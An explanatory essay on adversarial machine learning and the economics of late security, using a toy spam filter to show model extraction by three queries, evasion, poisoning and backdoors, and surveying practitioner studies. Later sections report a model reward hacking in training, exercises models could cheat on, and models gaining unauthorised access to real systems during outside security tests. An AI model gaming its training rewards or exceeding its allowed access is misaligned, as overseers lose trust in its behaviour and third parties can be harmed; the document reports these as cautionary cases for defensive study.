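# Why security comes late in machine-learning projects, and what developers know about the threats

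## How a machine-learning project runs and where it can be attacked

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The learned part, called the model, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters. Training is the search for values that fit the examples. Mail providers use such models to filter spam and banks use them to flag fraud, so spammers and fraudsters can gain from a model's mistakes. Researchers have long known how to cause these mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004.

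Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that work through a model's training data, inputs or outputs, and of the defences against them. These attacks are specific to machine learning (ML), unlike ordinary break-ins, phishing and stolen passwords, which can also compromise an ML system. Many teams consider ML-specific attacks only after they have built and released a system. Whether this delay does harm depends on the attack, because different attacks become possible at different stages of a project.

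### From data to a running service

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviewed published accounts of machine-learning projects and sorted the work into four stages: data management, model learning, verification and deployment. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) used seven, starting with understanding the problem. The two papers differ in how finely they divide the work, and five stages are enough here: data collection, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring.

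A very small spam filter can go through all five. For each message, it measures the amount of sales talk, *a* ("prize", "act now"), and the amount of ordinary office talk, *b* ("agenda", "minutes"). A message with neither is at (0, 0).

During data collection, the team gathers old messages and labels each one as spam or legitimate. It mostly measures how many messages it has, how many lack a label, and how many fields are empty or in the wrong format. Paleyes and colleagues list finding, cleaning, labelling and profiling data as the concerns of this stage. They discuss tampering separately, under security, which they treat as relevant to every stage.

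In training, a program adjusts the weights again and again so that the errors on the labelled messages shrink. The team watches the size of the error, the computing time and the bill. Suppose that the program settles on

score = 2*a* − *b* − 0.5

where a positive score means spam. Sales talk pushes a message towards the spam folder, and office talk pulls it back half as strongly.

Next, the team evaluates the filter by running it on messages kept out of training and counting the right and wrong verdicts. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter flags. The team may also use business figures, such as the number of complaints from users.

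At deployment, the model starts serving real users or being used in real decisions. Other software sends the filter a message through an interface and gets an answer back. Teams usually measure response time, machine load and uptime.

In principle, monitoring continues for as long as the service runs. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners (people who build, train or run machine-learning systems at work) for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found that 77% monitored their production systems. They mainly watched model performance, response time, resource use and drift, which is a change in the incoming data over time. Security was one of eight areas that respondents mentioned, but not one of the main four. Zimelewicz and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in early 2022 and asked instead what share of deployed projects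 had their models monitored. A third of respondents put it below 20%. Where teams did monitor, about 62% watched inputs and outputs and 13% watched fairness, while everything outside the listed options came to 6%. Neither sample was random, so the percentages are rough, but in neither survey were attacks among the main things teams monitored.

Paleyes and colleagues warn against reading the stages as a timeline, since they run partly in parallel and feed back into each other. For example, a spam filter that retrains on new mail every week repeats the data-collection stage each time.

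### Copying the filter

Extraction, which several studies call model stealing, means copying a model's function or parameters by querying it. The spam filter is easy to copy if its interface returns a probability along with the verdict. The filter is a logistic regression, a type of model that turns a score *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An attacker who guesses the type of model can copy the filter with three queries by converting each probability back into a score with *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

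| Query (*a*, *b*) | Probability returned | Score, from ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 |

The score at (0, 0) is the constant, −0.5. One unit of sales talk raises the score by 2, so the weight on *a* is 2. One unit of office talk lowers it by 1, so the weight on *b* is −1. The attacker now has the whole filter. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals barely changes the result, since 0.38, 0.82 and 0.18 still give weights of about 2.01 and −1.03.

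Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic regression with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, which can all be recovered with *d* + 1 suitable queries. On models they trained from public data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. The cost does not depend on how much data the owner gathered to train the model. They also extracted copies of models they had set up in their own accounts on the live Amazon and BigML services, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

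The obvious countermeasure is to return only the verdict, which slows the attacker down. The filter's verdict changes from legitimate to spam at *a* = 0.25 when *b* is 0, and at *a* = 0.75 when *b* is 1. The attacker can locate each of these points to within a thousandth by halving the interval ten times, and the straight line through them is the filter's entire boundary. This takes about twenty queries instead of three. For larger models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without probabilities as with them, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

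Such a neat solution is possible only for simple models. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that exact extraction is impossible in general and that even a functionally equivalent copy can be prohibitively hard to compute. Attackers of large models therefore settle for a close imitation or for part of the model, and researchers have since extracted parts of commercial language models.

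### Fooling it and corrupting it

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Using one is called evasion. A message at (1, 0) scores 1.5 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer adds enough office talk to raise *b* to 2, the score drops to 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the message reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged.

A spammer who has already extracted the weights can work out the smallest sufficient dose, *b* = 1.5, before sending anything, which is why Tramèr and colleagues describe extraction as a stepping stone to evasion. Researchers have used extraction this way against a real product, the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. They trained their own imitation of the system and used what they learned to get past the original. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild. Actual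 attackers seem to use cruder methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation.

Poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Suppose the spammer opens a few thousand mail accounts, sends them sales talk and presses "not spam" each time. The training set now contains messages labelled "legitimate" that have a high *a* and a *b* of zero. The training program can fit them only by lowering the weight on *a* or the constant, and with enough of them, sales talk stops counting as evidence of spam. Labelling office mail as spam instead pushes the weight on *b* up from −1 towards zero, or past it, and legitimate messages start to disappear from inboxes.

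An attacker can poison training data without using false labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which Nelson and colleagues used messages that really were spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat those words as suspicious. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's filter. An attacker with little money can now poison a fraction of the public datasets used to train large models.

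A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a nonsense word that always gets a message through. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be a breach of privacy if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Model inversion reconstructs typical training data from a model's answers, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition model.

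### Why accuracy is no measure of resistance

Suppose the filter classifies 985 of 1,000 test messages correctly. That figure is an average over past mail, in roughly the proportions in which it arrived. If no test message lies near (1, 2), the filter's behaviour there does not affect the figure, and a spammer could write every message to fall there. Accuracy is even less relevant to extraction, because three queries copy an excellent filter as well as a useless one. A backdoor does not change the score either, because its trigger does not occur in ordinary mail and so does not occur in the test.

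Crude poisoning is a partial exception. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that degrades a model across the board usually shows up in accuracy, precision and recall. Targeted poisoning and backdoors affect only a small set of inputs and do not show up in the same way. Even crude poisoning shows up only if the test data are clean. If a team takes its test set from the same poisoned data, the test set will contain false labels too.

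### Where each weakness is cheapest to close

The time to defend against extraction is when the team designs the interface. At that point, returning only a verdict, without probabilities, and capping the number of queries per account are simple settings. A year later, customers may have built software that uses the probabilities and breaks without them. No setting can recover a model that someone has already copied. Retraining does not help either, because the new weights leak through the same interface. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what an outsider can learn about any single training record, does not protect the model. Even early measures give incomplete protection, since Vassilev and colleagues caution that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

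Developers have to counter adversarial examples during training, because the interface cannot distinguish a disguised sales pitch at (1, 2) from an honest message with the same measurements. In adversarial training, the best-known remedy, developers create altered inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them. With enough messages like (1, 2) labelled as spam, the weight on *b* might shrink from −1 to −0.5. The disguised message would then score 0.5 and the filter would stop it. To get through, the spammer would need *b* = 3 instead of 1.5.

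But a colleague's cheerful newsletter at (0.6, 1), which the old filter let through with a score of −0.3, now scores 0.2 and goes to the spam folder. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data in real models too, and that it takes a lot of computation because the program has to keep generating new attacks while it trains. A team that adds it after release has to train, evaluate and deploy the model again, which it could have avoided by including adversarial training from the start.

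Poisoning is easiest to deal with before training begins. The team can restrict who supplies and labels messages, record where each one came from, and discard the ones that look wrong. Nelson and colleagues also proposed testing a message by adding it to the training set and leaving it out if accuracy falls. At this stage, the team can remove a false label by deleting one message. After training, the label's influence has spread through all the weights, and the team has to notice the problem, trace it to its source, clean the data and train again.

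### Why nobody can patch a weight

A programmer who finds a faulty rule in ordinary software, such as "let through every message with the word *agenda*", deletes or corrects that line. The formula 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 has no such line. Spam at (1, 2) gets through because of the −1 in front of *b*, which also keeps legitimate office mail out of the spam folder. Changing the −1 by hand changes the score of every message that contains office talk, as the newsletter showed. In a filter with two weights, someone can at least identify the number responsible, but a neural network may spread the same behaviour over millions of weights.

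Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, call the weaknesses of learning algorithms inherent limitations that nobody can yet fix completely. The history of defences supports this view. Vassilev and colleagues report that two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another group later defeated thirteen published defences. Widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptographic algorithms have, so a defence counts as good until someone breaks it. A team that discovers a backdoor can prune the network or retrain it, but some backdoors survive retraining of the last few layers on clean data. Without an assumption about how the attacker works, a team also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

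The difference between patching software and retraining a model can be overstated. Developers can patch the software around a model like any other software, and the respondents of Naveed and colleagues mentioned responding to security problems with input filtering, rate limits, access controls and changes of access keys. A mail provider, for example, can block a sender within minutes. Such measures block one route to the weakness but don't change the weights. The difference also depends on the size of the model, since retraining the two-weight filter takes a moment, while retraining a model that took months to train accounts for most of the effort of fixing it.

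### What counts as late

Late security is security work that begins after the stage at which the weakness could have been prevented, often after deployment. Whether the work is late therefore depends on the weakness, not the launch date. A team that first asks where its labels came from during evaluation is late, even though no user has touched the filter yet. If the team decides just before release to withhold probabilities, that decision is on time because the interface has not opened. No known method prevents adversarial examples altogether, so work on them is late if it begins after the training run that could have included the best available defence. Late security is not necessarily a mistake, since putting it off can be sensible if an attack would gain little and the defence requires a lot of resources.

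In interviews and surveys, it is easy to confuse security that a team adds late with security that it never adds. A practitioner who reports no defence against poisoning may work for a company that will add one next year or for one that never will.

Monitoring after release can still be timely. Naveed and colleagues point out that testing cannot ensure correct behaviour after deployment, because small changes in the data or the surroundings can alter a model's output. A spam filter's training set cannot contain the wording that spammers will adopt next year, so the team can only watch for it after release. If the filter retrains every week, checking each new batch of data is also timely, because the check comes before the training it protects. The attackers who targeted Gmail made their poisoned messages after the filter's release, counting on its continual updates. Monitoring is late security,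 however, if a team watches for bursts of suspicious queries because nobody decided what the interface should return.

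## Why performance, launch dates and cost come before security

A team learns its spam filter's accuracy from a routine test, but it has to spend extra time to find out how many queries a rival would need to copy the filter, or how many false labels would spoil it. Without that work, a manager comparing two versions can see which one catches more spam or will be ready sooner, but not which would be harder to attack. In interviews, practitioners give time, cost and accuracy as their reasons for leaving defences out. Security economics, the study of who pays for protection and who gains from it, explains why sensible managers give in to these pressures.

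In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technology does. The first workshop on the subject was held in June 2002, according to his *Security Economics* (2012). Anderson and Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security*, a survey of the new field, that incentives were becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable.

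### Why good security earns so little

Anderson used a calculation to show that a defender can do far more testing than an attacker and still probably not stop the attack. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Testing therefore finds one bug every thousand hours. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with 10 million hours, ten thousand times as many, finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his own inputs, but his conclusion holds either way.)

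Anderson mentions one way out of this trap, a single fix that removes many bugs at once. Adversarial training is roughly such a fix, because it covers a whole class of altered inputs. But the team still cannot point to an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. A manager who paid for the defence sees a higher bill and no incidents that year, but managers who paid nothing usually see no incidents either.

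Launching early, by contrast, brings in customers. Anderson lists three features of software markets that make speed valuable: a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy costs a lot and later copies almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. One firm may end up with most of the market, so a firm that spends six months on security can lose the market to one that does not. Anderson quotes the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

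A seller also needs outside developers to build on its product, and security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain the weak access controls in 1990s Windows. The spam filter's interface has the same conflict, because the probabilities that help an attacker copy the filter also help an honest customer decide which messages to check by hand.

The market for large AI models fits this picture only in part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026), none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the lead among paid models for long, and freely downloadable models are only about four months behind, so customers evidently do switch. But more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. When a product earns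 most of its money in its first six months, a delay is expensive even if no company wins the market permanently. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

The seller often bears only part of the loss from an attack. Anderson's best evidence comes from fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money better, and they had much less fraud. This evidence compares only a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference in fraud is hard to explain by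 technical knowledge alone, because the banks ran similar machines.

Losses can also fall on strangers, as when attackers hijack computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects his own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop the machine being used against Amazon.

This reasoning suggests that machine-learning firms will take some attacks more seriously than others. When a competitor extracts a model, the model's owner bears most of the loss. But when someone works out that a patient's record was in the training data, the patient suffers first, and when a scam gets past a filter, the recipient does. The loss can also spread from one developer to another. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports Anthropic's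 warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Each company therefore benefits from its rivals' caution without paying for it.

A firm could still recover the cost of a defence if buyers could recognise a secure product and would pay more for it. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, but the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Buyers then notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a bank can compare two fraud detectors' accuracy on its own records but cannot easily compare their resistance to poisoning, so the seller of the more resistant one cannot charge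 more for it.

*Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), a post on the blog TaoSecurity, quotes Anderson and Moore as saying that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers are not compensated for strengthening their code. The problem is worse in machine learning than in the used-car market because the developer of a model, unlike the seller of a car, may not know the product's faults. Researchers have broken many defences that looked sound.

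Independent certification is the usual remedy. Anderson objects that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, and so can choose whoever asks the fewest questions. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Under an earlier American scheme, the government evaluated products it was going to rely on itself, so it had no reason to be lenient.

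### One defence, four firms

Suppose a defence for a firm's fraud detector would cost $120,000, including the revenue lost through a later launch. A successful attack would cause $3 million in losses, and the defence would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 2%. The expected benefit in the first year is 0.08 × $3,000,000 = $240,000, twice the cost, so the defence is worth buying when everyone's losses are counted.

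The firm, however, compares the cost with its own expected benefit, which depends on how much of the loss it would bear and how much it thinks the defence would help.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Reduction it believes in | Benefit it expects | Buys for $120,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 points | $240,000 | Yes |
| One third | 8 points | $80,000 | No |
| All | 1 point | $30,000 | No |
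| One third | 1 point | $10,000 | No |

The firm that bears a third of the loss knows exactly what the defence does. It declines the defence because its customers and their banks would bear the other $2 million. A training course on adversarial machine learning would not change that decision, but a contract or law that made the firm liable for at least half the loss would.

The firm in the third row declines the defence because it believes the defence would hardly help. Increasing its liability would not change that decision, since it already bears all of the loss. It would buy the defence if it expected a reduction of 4 points or more, so a convincing test or a reported attack on a competitor might persuade it.

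Lack of knowledge and lack of liability are therefore separate barriers, and a firm may face both. The firm in the last row expects a benefit of $10,000. That figure would rise to $80,000 if the firm learned the true effect of the defence, or to $30,000 if it became liable for the whole loss but learned nothing. Neither change alone would persuade it to buy the defence. A survey respondent who knows all about poisoning may therefore still work for a firm that has no reason to pay for protection.

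The calculation includes only one year of benefits. If the defence keeps working and the product stays in use for two years, the firm that bears a third of the loss expects a benefit of $160,000 and buys the defence. A short planning horizon can therefore lead a firm to refuse the defence, just as low liability can. An attacker who adapts can have the same effect, because breaking the defence after six months halves the first year's benefit.

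### Why a firm may wait

The table assumes that the firm decides once, but it can also wait until it knows whether anyone wants the product. Suppose that the defence costs $120,000 now or $250,000 later, when the team would have to retrain the model and change an interface that customers already use. The product has a 40% chance of surviving. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × $250,000 = $100,000, which is $20,000 less than acting now. A firm that acts now has a 60% chance of spending $120,000 to protect a product it then abandons. If there are no other costs, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of survival is below 48%.

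If the firm would bear the whole loss, going without the defence costs it an expected $240,000 a year, or $20,000 a month. One month with an unprotected product in public use therefore cancels the saving from waiting. After six months, the expected cost of waiting is $100,000 + $120,000 = $220,000, compared with $120,000 for early protection.

A firm that bears a third of the loss counts only about $6,700 a month, so it would break even after three months. A firm that bears all of the loss but expects a 1-point reduction counts $2,500 a month and would break even after eight months. Both comparisons assume the firm will eventually have to add the defence if the product survives, perhaps because a large customer insists on it. The barriers that lead firms to refuse a defence also make them wait too long to add one.

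Waiting to add security makes most sense before the product has users. If a team can test the idea in an internal trial, nobody outside can query the model, and the exposure may be close to zero. The team can then drop the ideas that fail without having spent effort securing them, and protect the rest before release. Waiting is harder to justify if the team tests demand by putting the prototype on the open internet, because the product is exposed before anyone knows whether the team will keep it. It is also harder to justify when later work cannot undo the harm, such as when someone copies the model.

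How much work a late repair takes depends on how soon the team notices the problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of a model's training in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means collecting rewards in training without doing the assigned task. It went back to a version saved before the model had learned to do this, and it changed the exercises. Nobody had attacked the model, but the example shows how saved versions and close monitoring can keep a repair small. If Anthropic had noticed the problem only after release, it would have had to repeat much more of the training.

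### What defences cost in accuracy and computing

A defence adds work and delay, and it also makes the model worse or more expensive, which the team notices at once. Adversarial training uses most of its computing to search for a damaging change to each example. With a ten-step search, the network processes every example about eleven times instead of once, so a training run that would have cost $10,000 costs about $110,000. Cheaper variants take a single step, but developers have to check that the model also withstands changes found by longer searches.

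The RobustBench leaderboard lists how accurately image classifiers label unaltered pictures and pictures altered by a standard set of attacks. In its best-known test, the classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. RobustBench's baseline, an ordinary network, gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones. The leading entries of 2024 got about 94% of the unaltered pictures and about 74% of the altered ones right.

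The comparison of one point of accuracy lost with 74 points of resistance gained makes the defence look better than it is, because the leading entries were much larger networks than the baseline and had far more training data. Networks of the same period without such defences scored above 99% on the same photographs, so the loss was closer to five points. The defended network still misclassified about a quarter of the altered pictures, and the test covers only one kind of change. A spammer who rewrites a message, for example, does not have to keep the changes within a 3% limit.

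If a defence lowered a model's accuracy by five percentage points, a service that makes a million decisions a month would make 50,000 more mistakes every month, whether or not anyone ever attacked it. Customers would complain, and a competitor with an undefended model could advertise its higher accuracy. A firm that includes the cost of those mistakes may rightly reject a defence that looked cheap when it counted only salaries and computers.

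Differentially private training is meant to protect the privacy of people in the training data. In ordinary training, each record changes the model's weights slightly. The private version computes each record's change separately, scales down any change above a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. The limit also reduces the influence of poisoned records when there are only a few. The noise hides useful patterns as well as personal ones, especially patterns that occur in only a few records. Computing each change separately takes extra memory and time.

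A DeepMind team reported about 81% accuracy in 2022 with private training from scratch on the photographs that RobustBench uses, against about 95% for ordinary training. The loss depends on how much noise the developer adds and how much data there is. Developers can reduce it by training on public data before adding the private records, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the private records. A hospital may accept the loss because it has a duty towards its patients, but a firm that classifies photographs of furniture has no obvious reason to, because it gains little from the protection.

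### Coding assistants and later checking

New tools can also change when developers think about security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them work with an AI coding assistant. The engineers could choose to build a function for updating user profiles, start a new project or repair a fault in a file-upload program. The instructions did not mention security, so that the researchers could see who would raise it.

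By the researchers' main count, all 14 left security out of their first request to the assistant, though one passage of the paper gives the number as 12. Only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the assistant's code would let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the assistant, after it had finished, whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one he had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still contained weaknesses.

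Lack of knowledge does not explain this well, because several participants had described the relevant weaknesses in the interview a few minutes earlier. One might also expect the interview to have made them think about security. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would notice a problem. Bappy and colleagues conclude that security thinking had moved from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. One engineer said that security took "a backseat" in his head when he used the tools. Another blamed executives who pushed the tools without understanding the risks.

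Time may be one reason for the move. An engineer in the study said that work which once took a month or more now took a week. If the assistant makes writing code much faster but careful review takes as long as before, review takes up a larger share of the project's time and becomes more tempting to cut.

The study had only 15 participants and no comparison group working without an assistant, so it cannot show that the tools caused the omission. One participant said that he would not have accepted the same code in his real job. Three participants were machine-learning engineers, but the tasks involved ordinary software security, such as checking who may edit a profile, rather than extraction, adversarial examples or poisoning. The study still adds a complication for the firms in the table, because an engineer can know that a defence is worth $240,000 and not think of it while there is time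 to include it cheaply.

### What frontier laboratories did in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models compete on speed, yet in 2026 two of them slowed down for the sake of security, which this account does not easily explain.

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic said it did this because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its newest model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

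The effort began before Anthropic knew about the incidents that made its security a public issue. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during three security tests run in an outside company's test environment. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic did not start reviewing its test records until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

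Anthropic acknowledges that the spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The effort had concentrated on protecting the company's own assets, for example by cutting the number of accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. A theft of weights would hurt Anthropic directly, whereas part of the harm from a badly contained test falls on strangers. One would expect this pattern from Anderson's cash-machine example, but a single case cannot establish it. Anthropic may simply have underestimated the danger, like the firm that believed in a 1-point reduction. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and asked the partners who run them to commit to stricter practices.

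Speed had also caused trouble in training. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults, including some that a model could cheat on. Some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This happened even though the company had known about the problem for several model generations and had been building tools to address it.

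In August, OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic went further in the autumn. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the weights and improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches human values. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. This is early security in the strict sense because the work comes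 before the training run it is meant to protect.

Outsiders have little means of checking the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution.

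These decisions fit the version of the economic argument in the table, but count against a cruder one in which competition always puts the launch first. A firm that bears a third of the loss and knows that the defence removes 8 percentage points of risk would not buy it if the possible loss were $3 million, but would if it exceeded $4.5 million. As models become more capable, a theft or an accident can do far more damage, and the developer's own losses grow too. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. A sincere concern for safety, or a wish to look responsible before a share sale, would lead to the same decisions.

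Few firms could copy them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and puts its staff at about 5,300 at the end of September. A start-up with eight engineers and money for nine months cannot stop other work for three months to harden its systems. Even Anthropic does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In October, thezvi read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own, and the delay announced in November is at most a partial exception. Amodei called for binding rules, arguing that one careless developer could put the public at risk even if most others followed safety standards.

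## Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations (2020)

A firm may refuse a defence because it does not know what the defence would do, even if the firm would bear the whole loss from an attack. To find out how much organisations knew, Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 of them for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, which sells machine learning as an online service. They asked whether the organisations could protect their ML systems, detect attacks and respond to them.

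Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. By the paper's count, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. The remaining six included a publisher, a food processor and a translation service. None were start-ups, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. At each organisation, the team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organisations, one person did both jobs.

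The organisations interviewed were likely to know more than most about attacks on machine learning. Ten were in cybersecurity, and all 28 had fairly mature machine-learning programmes and knew how to build security into ordinary software. If these organisations knew little about ML-specific attacks, a typical small company probably knew even less. But Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the participants, so readers cannot use the counts to estimate rates for industry as a whole.

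### Important, but not yet anyone's job

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Those six were all large organisations or government bodies.

A security analyst said the main threats to his organisation were malware and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a chosen person). Adversarial machine learning, he said, "looks futuristic". He may have been right about his own organisation's priorities, but the interviewers did not check whether anyone had attacked its models. An ML engineer did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but he wanted to know how it would fail and what the worst outcome would be. A manager would need the same information to decide whether a defence was worth its cost.

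Sixteen of the organisations built their models with toolkits such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, ten bought machine learning as a service, and two built their systems from scratch. Many security analysts expected the toolkits' algorithms to resist adversarial manipulation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they were relying on their experience of ordinary software, where a library from Google or Facebook has usually gone through heavy security testing.

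That experience is a poor guide here because a toolkit supplies the training program but not the training data. Even if Google removed every bug from TensorFlow, the spam filter would still learn weights that a spammer can exploit.

Customers of online services made a similar assumption. One respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. This is partly reasonable because a customer who rents a finished face-recognition model cannot retrain it. But a customer who trains a model on the provider's computers still chooses the data, and a customer who builds a model into a public product decides which answers outsiders see. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) points out that some of the security work therefore falls to the customer, and that the customers in the study had not realised this.

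### Which attack would hurt most

The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation to choose the one that would affect it most.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Extraction ("model stealing") | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These answers measure concern rather than awareness, because the interviewers had just gone through the attacks with people who mostly had no working knowledge of them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse, was notorious. A financial technology firm cited Tay to explain its choice. A large retailer worried instead that someone might reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm.

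Nobody chose any of the other five attacks, which included attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, flaws in the software that a model depends on, and a dishonest provider that recovers a customer's training data. Yet 26 of the 28 organisations relied on outside toolkits or services. Their trust in suppliers may explain why none chose these attacks, although the count would also miss any organisation that ranked the supply chain second. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples either, such as altered road signs, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones.

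Kumar and colleagues also write that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, but their own count does not support this. Organisations chose model inversion and membership inference, the two attacks on the list that most directly expose personal data, a combined seven times, compared with ten for poisoning.

### Totals that do not match

The paper's best-known figure, given in its introduction, is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The results section instead gives 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer satisfactorily. Adding those three to the 22 makes 25, so the introduction may count a missing answer as a lack of tools. The table behind the result also uses a different question, whether the organisation secures its ML systems today, and an organisation could have suitable tools without using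 them.

The proportion is almost the same in the introduction (89%) and the results (88%), but it would fall to 79% if all three organisations that gave no answer had good defences. The introduction's version spread more widely. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) repeated it eight months later as a finding about 28 "businesses", although the sample included governments and non-profits.

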